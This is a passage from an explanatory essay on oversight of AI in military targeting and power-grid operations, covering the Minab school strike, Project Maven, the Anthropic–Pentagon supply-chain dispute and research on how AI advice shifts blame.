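Supporters of responsible AI reply that oversight and speed don't have to conflict. The Pentagon argued in its 2022 plan that trustworthy systems spread faster because people hesitate less to use them. GAO accepts this reasoning and warned that the missing charter and empty posts could slow the fielding of AI, according to ExecutiveGov. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI".

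GAO's survey doesn't test the claim, because it doesn't compare how quickly well-supervised and poorly supervised projects came into use. The cases described earlier offer some evidence.

Project Maven is the best evidence that the need to win over users can improve military AI. Special forces in Somalia unplugged an early version. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps were sceptical, but came to use later versions that developers had improved on the soldiers' advice. Both groups were free to reject bad software, so the developers had to make it dependable to get it adopted.

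Users can't always refuse an AI tool, and an organisation that can require them to use it has less need to earn their trust. The Pentagon made GenAI.mil mandatory, so staff will use it whether or not anyone has shown that it works well.

Lavender is a harder case. Checking its selections by hand sped up the army's adoption of it, as the reply predicts. But according to Abraham's sources, the army later lowered the threshold on some days and cut some reviews to about 20 seconds, so the result of the check no longer applied to the system in use. Oversight that ends with approval can speed up adoption without making the system safer, so it matters that three of the ten Pentagon officials didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems.

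Clear rules can encourage adoption even when they don't make a system more dependable. The 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group. Experts told Breaking Defense that this turned a vague review into a procedure developers could follow, without adding major new limits on what they could build. A developer who knows which approvals a weapon needs is less likely to abandon it out of uncertainty.

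Good oversight should sometimes slow adoption on the grid. In the earlier example, the line-switching software's expected blackout loss was twice its savings. An honest assessment would lead the utility to reject the software, or to buy it only with a dispatcher who catches at least half of the dangerous actions, so that the expected loss is no greater than the savings. The risk was much lower for document search at Diablo Canyon, and the plant's safety committee had no objection, but it learned of the purchase too late to have sped it up.

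The reply therefore holds for systems that work, if users can refuse the ones that don't. GAO could test it more directly by revisiting the same ten projects to find out which came into routine use, how long that took, and whether anyone still monitors them.

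## Who answers for a decision that AI helped to make?

In the US power industry, the utility answers for breaking reliability rules, whatever its software advised. Military responsibility is harder to establish. The Pentagon hasn't published its report on the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, or publicly held anyone responsible. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI helps decision-makers escape blame, and no public evidence shows that an organisation adopted AI for that purpose.

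### Can a machine leave nobody to blame?

People usually blame someone for a harm only if that person had some control over it and could have foreseen it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can undermine both conditions. An engineer who writes a fixed rule can predict what it will do. If a program learns its own rules and keeps changing them in use, neither the engineer nor the user may be able to predict its behaviour. Matthias argued that it would be unfair to blame either of them for harm they couldn't foresee, and he called the resulting lack of anyone to hold responsible a responsibility gap.

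Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets. The commander who sent it couldn't predict which targets it would choose, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use these weapons, because a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for each death.

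Critics reply that people become responsible when they choose to use the system. A commander who sends an unpredictable weapon into a town gambles with other people's lives, much like one who fires inaccurate artillery at it. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that governments should regulate how much risk such weapons may impose, and on whom. Officials would then answer for setting too loose a limit, designers for failing to meet it, and commanders for using the weapon where it wasn't designed to work.

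That reply is weaker when a supplier has misled the buyer about the risk, or when a dozen people each make a small mistake that would have been harmless alone. Philosophers call the second case the problem of many hands, and it can arise without AI.

Having a person approve each action may not be enough to avoid the gap in decision support. The officer in the earlier example has full authority but only 36 seconds to approve each target, and so has almost no chance of discovering that the file is wrong.

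### The operator as a crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described a different danger, that the wrong person is blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early accounts blamed largely on operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the operators' panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

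Responsibility was less clear in a later case, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly predicted her path, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez had been looking at a phone and deserved some of the blame, but had no say in how Uber set up the car.

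### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. Bloomberg's investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), put the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials.

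Public evidence shows that the building was a school. It stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website.

Most of what is known about the mistake comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They told Bloomberg that the military's files still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

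The officials also said that some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Maven had helped cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, so people had less time to notice a problem themselves.

Former military officials told Semafor that humans rather than AI were to blame because people had supplied the outdated data, according to Military Times. Both accounts can be true, since some staff may have left the record uncorrected while others trusted Maven to catch such errors.

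Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to a person familiar with the work, the company added a feature after the strike that rechecks intelligence for signs that a target should be disqualified. This suggests such a check was feasible, but it doesn't suggest that Palantir had promised one before.

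The Pentagon says the Minab school strike is still under investigation. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said humans keep the final say over what to attack, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. In July President Trump doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

A UN fact-finding mission reached a firmer conclusion in September, saying that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another the same day were war crimes. The finding isn't binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes, though courts could later use the evidence.

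### Who made the choices behind the strike?

Several people and organisations shaped the decision before anyone launched a missile.

| Choice | Who made it, on public accounts | What remains unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Military intelligence staff kept an outdated record | Why the 2019 note never reached the targeting database |
| Tempo | The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first assault | Whether anyone warned that there was too little time |
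| Civilian-harm staff | Hegseth cut the teams by about 90% | Whether a full team would have caught the error |
| Approval procedure | Central Command carried out the attack; accounts don't say who set each check | Who approved the school, and how long they spent on it |
| Software | Palantir built Maven and the Pentagon deployed it | What Maven showed about the site |

Central Command's civilian-harm team fell from ten people to one. If each check took, say, 15 minutes, ten people could check 1,000 targets in 25 hours each, but one person would need more than six 40-hour weeks. The officials said that nobody from the team reviewed the school, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders hadn't involved the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine but weren't compulsory.

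Claude's role is also unknown. Military Times reports that Maven used the model to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes, but no published account shows that Claude did either for the school. The officials said investigators had nearly finished their report months before September. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that the military had also delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike.

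On the published facts, Minab doesn't fit Matthias's responsibility gap, because the known error was an old record that people could have corrected, and one analyst had spotted the changes. It looks more like a problem of many hands. If the Pentagon's report blames only the staff who trusted Maven, they will become a moral crumple zone, because other people chose the data, the tempo and the staffing. Blaming "the AI" would protect those people as well as the staff.

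Old data led the United States to make a similar mistake without AI, long before Maven. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because maps and databases didn't show that the embassy had moved there. The CIA, which had proposed the target, dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

### Who may limit what a model does?

Palantir leaves responsibility for the data with its customer. Anthropic wanted some control over how the Pentagon used its model, and the Pentagon refused.

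In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't anticipate. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

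The Pentagon argued that the law should set the limits, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto a military operation. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank on the Pentagon's side, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier's control over lawful uses makes vital software uncertain in operations.

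On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The Pentagon formally issued the designation under two laws in early March, and Anthropic challenged its use of each law in a different court.

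| | California district court, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Could Anthropic affect Claude? | Not after delivery | Yes, mainly by training limits into it |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

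The rulings conflict less about the technology than they seem to. Judge Rita Lin, in California, found it undisputed that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit considered an earlier stage, when Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held that such training counts as manipulating the product under the wider law, even without bad intent.

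The judges disagree about motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, while Katsas saw a failed contract negotiation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that was open about its safety limits (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refused to send unprotected staff into a war zone would now be a supply-chain risk.

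On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

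The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work for it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the appeals ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using Claude. Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The restrictions he described are broader than the two in Lin's account of the negotiations.

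These rulings don't settle who would be responsible if Claude contributed to a wrongful strike. But if choosing how to use a system makes someone responsible, a customer that insists on making that choice for every lawful use takes on more responsibility. It can't easily blame the supplier for a use the supplier tried to prohibit.

The dispute also doesn't show that the Pentagon rejects models it can't understand. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. Its remaining objection was that it didn't trust Anthropic, and it kept buying models from other companies.

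### On the grid, the utility pays

Power companies work under rules that assign much of the responsibility before anything goes wrong. A major reason is the blackout of August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed without warning, and for more than an hour its operators didn't realise they were missing alarms.

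Despite the software fault, US and Canadian investigators criticised FirstEnergy for failing to understand the state of its own system and for letting trees grow into its lines. But the reliability standards of the time were voluntary, so nobody could fine the company for breaking them. Congress changed the law in 2005, and mandatory standards took effect in 2007.

Employers must now give their certified operators authority to act, including by cutting off customers in an emergency. After a large failure, federal regulators and the industry's standards body can investigate and demand records. The maximum fine, originally $1 million a day for each violation, has risen with inflation to more than $1.5 million.

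In February 2008 an engineer at Florida Power & Light switched off two layers of protection while examining a faulty switch. A short circuit then spread into a blackout that affected nearly a million customers. The engineer was the obvious person to blame, but the company agreed in 2009 to pay a $25 million settlement, without admitting that it had broken the rules.

This makes it harder for a utility to use its operator as a crumple zone, at least with the regulator. The standards bind the company and make no exception for bad advice from software. If an AI assistant told the dispatcher in the Seattle example that a line was safe and the utility then broke an operating limit, the utility would still have to explain the violation. Investigators could also ask whether the utility had tested the assistant and trained the dispatcher.

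In many US states, courts and approved service terms protect utilities from customers' claims over blackouts unless the utility was grossly negligent. A utility can therefore be fined heavily without having to compensate a shop that lost a freezer full of food.

### Does AI advice change who is liable?

The law of war requires a commander to take feasible steps to verify a target, whether or not they use software. AI may affect what counts as feasible. If a tool can recheck a target's file in seconds, a commander who doesn't use it has a weaker excuse. But a sincere mistake isn't usually a war crime, so a commander who reasonably trusted a bad recommendation might escape punishment. The state can still be responsible for what its forces did.

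Victims also struggle to sue. The families of those killed by the USS Vincennes sued the US government and companies that had helped build the Aegis system. In 1992 a US appeals court dismissed the case, holding that the law didn't allow such claims over combat. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. An AI supplier might get similar protection for software that US forces use in combat.

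Civilian suppliers may face more claims in Europe. A revised EU directive treats software as a product, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. People injured by defective software could then claim compensation from its maker without proving carelessness. They could still sue the company that used the software.

AI advice can also change how jurors see a decision. In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. They judged the doctor more favourably for accepting AI advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI advised unusual care, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection.

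In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, participants judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and 73% when the AI had found it. An operator who expects to be judged the same way has a reason to follow an AI even when their own judgement is better, because overruling it leaves a record that others can use against them.

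### Is blame a reason to adopt AI?

A manager who cares about blame may choose a worse system, or reject a better one. Suppose the current method goes wrong 2% of the time and each failure costs the manager 100 points of blame, an expected cost of 2 points. One AI system fails 3% of the time, but its supplier takes half the blame, so the manager's expected cost is only 1.5. Another fails just 1% of the time, but colleagues would blame the manager three times as harshly for trying something unfamiliar, which makes the cost 3. The manager would buy the system that fails most often and turn down the safest. (The numbers are invented.)

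Experiments offer some support for the idea that people can shift blame onto machines. In a laboratory study, Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl (2022) found that decision-makers avoided punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person. But in James Igoe Walsh's 2015 survey experiment about autonomous weapons, participants still held political and military leaders responsible for failures, and they also blamed the weapons' designers.

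Walsh's scenario is closer to Minab, where critics have asked about the software and also about Hegseth's staff cuts and the administration's haste. Neither experiment tested whether the prospect of less blame makes an organisation buy AI. An official with that motive would be unlikely to write it down, so the lack of documents showing that motive is weak evidence against it.

There is more evidence that people worry about answering for AI. Admiral Bradley argued for caution because machines can't be held accountable, and utility managers have to worry about fines. That fear may stop organizations from adopting dangerous tools, but it may also stop them from adopting tools that would prevent blackouts.

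Organisations can also blame people for delay. Hegseth's January memo lists testing as a possible "blocker", so a Pentagon official who insists on another month of it may have to justify the wait. The wish to avoid blame could therefore speed up adoption at the Pentagon but slow it at utilities, where an official who skips that month of testing may have to explain the decision to a regulator.
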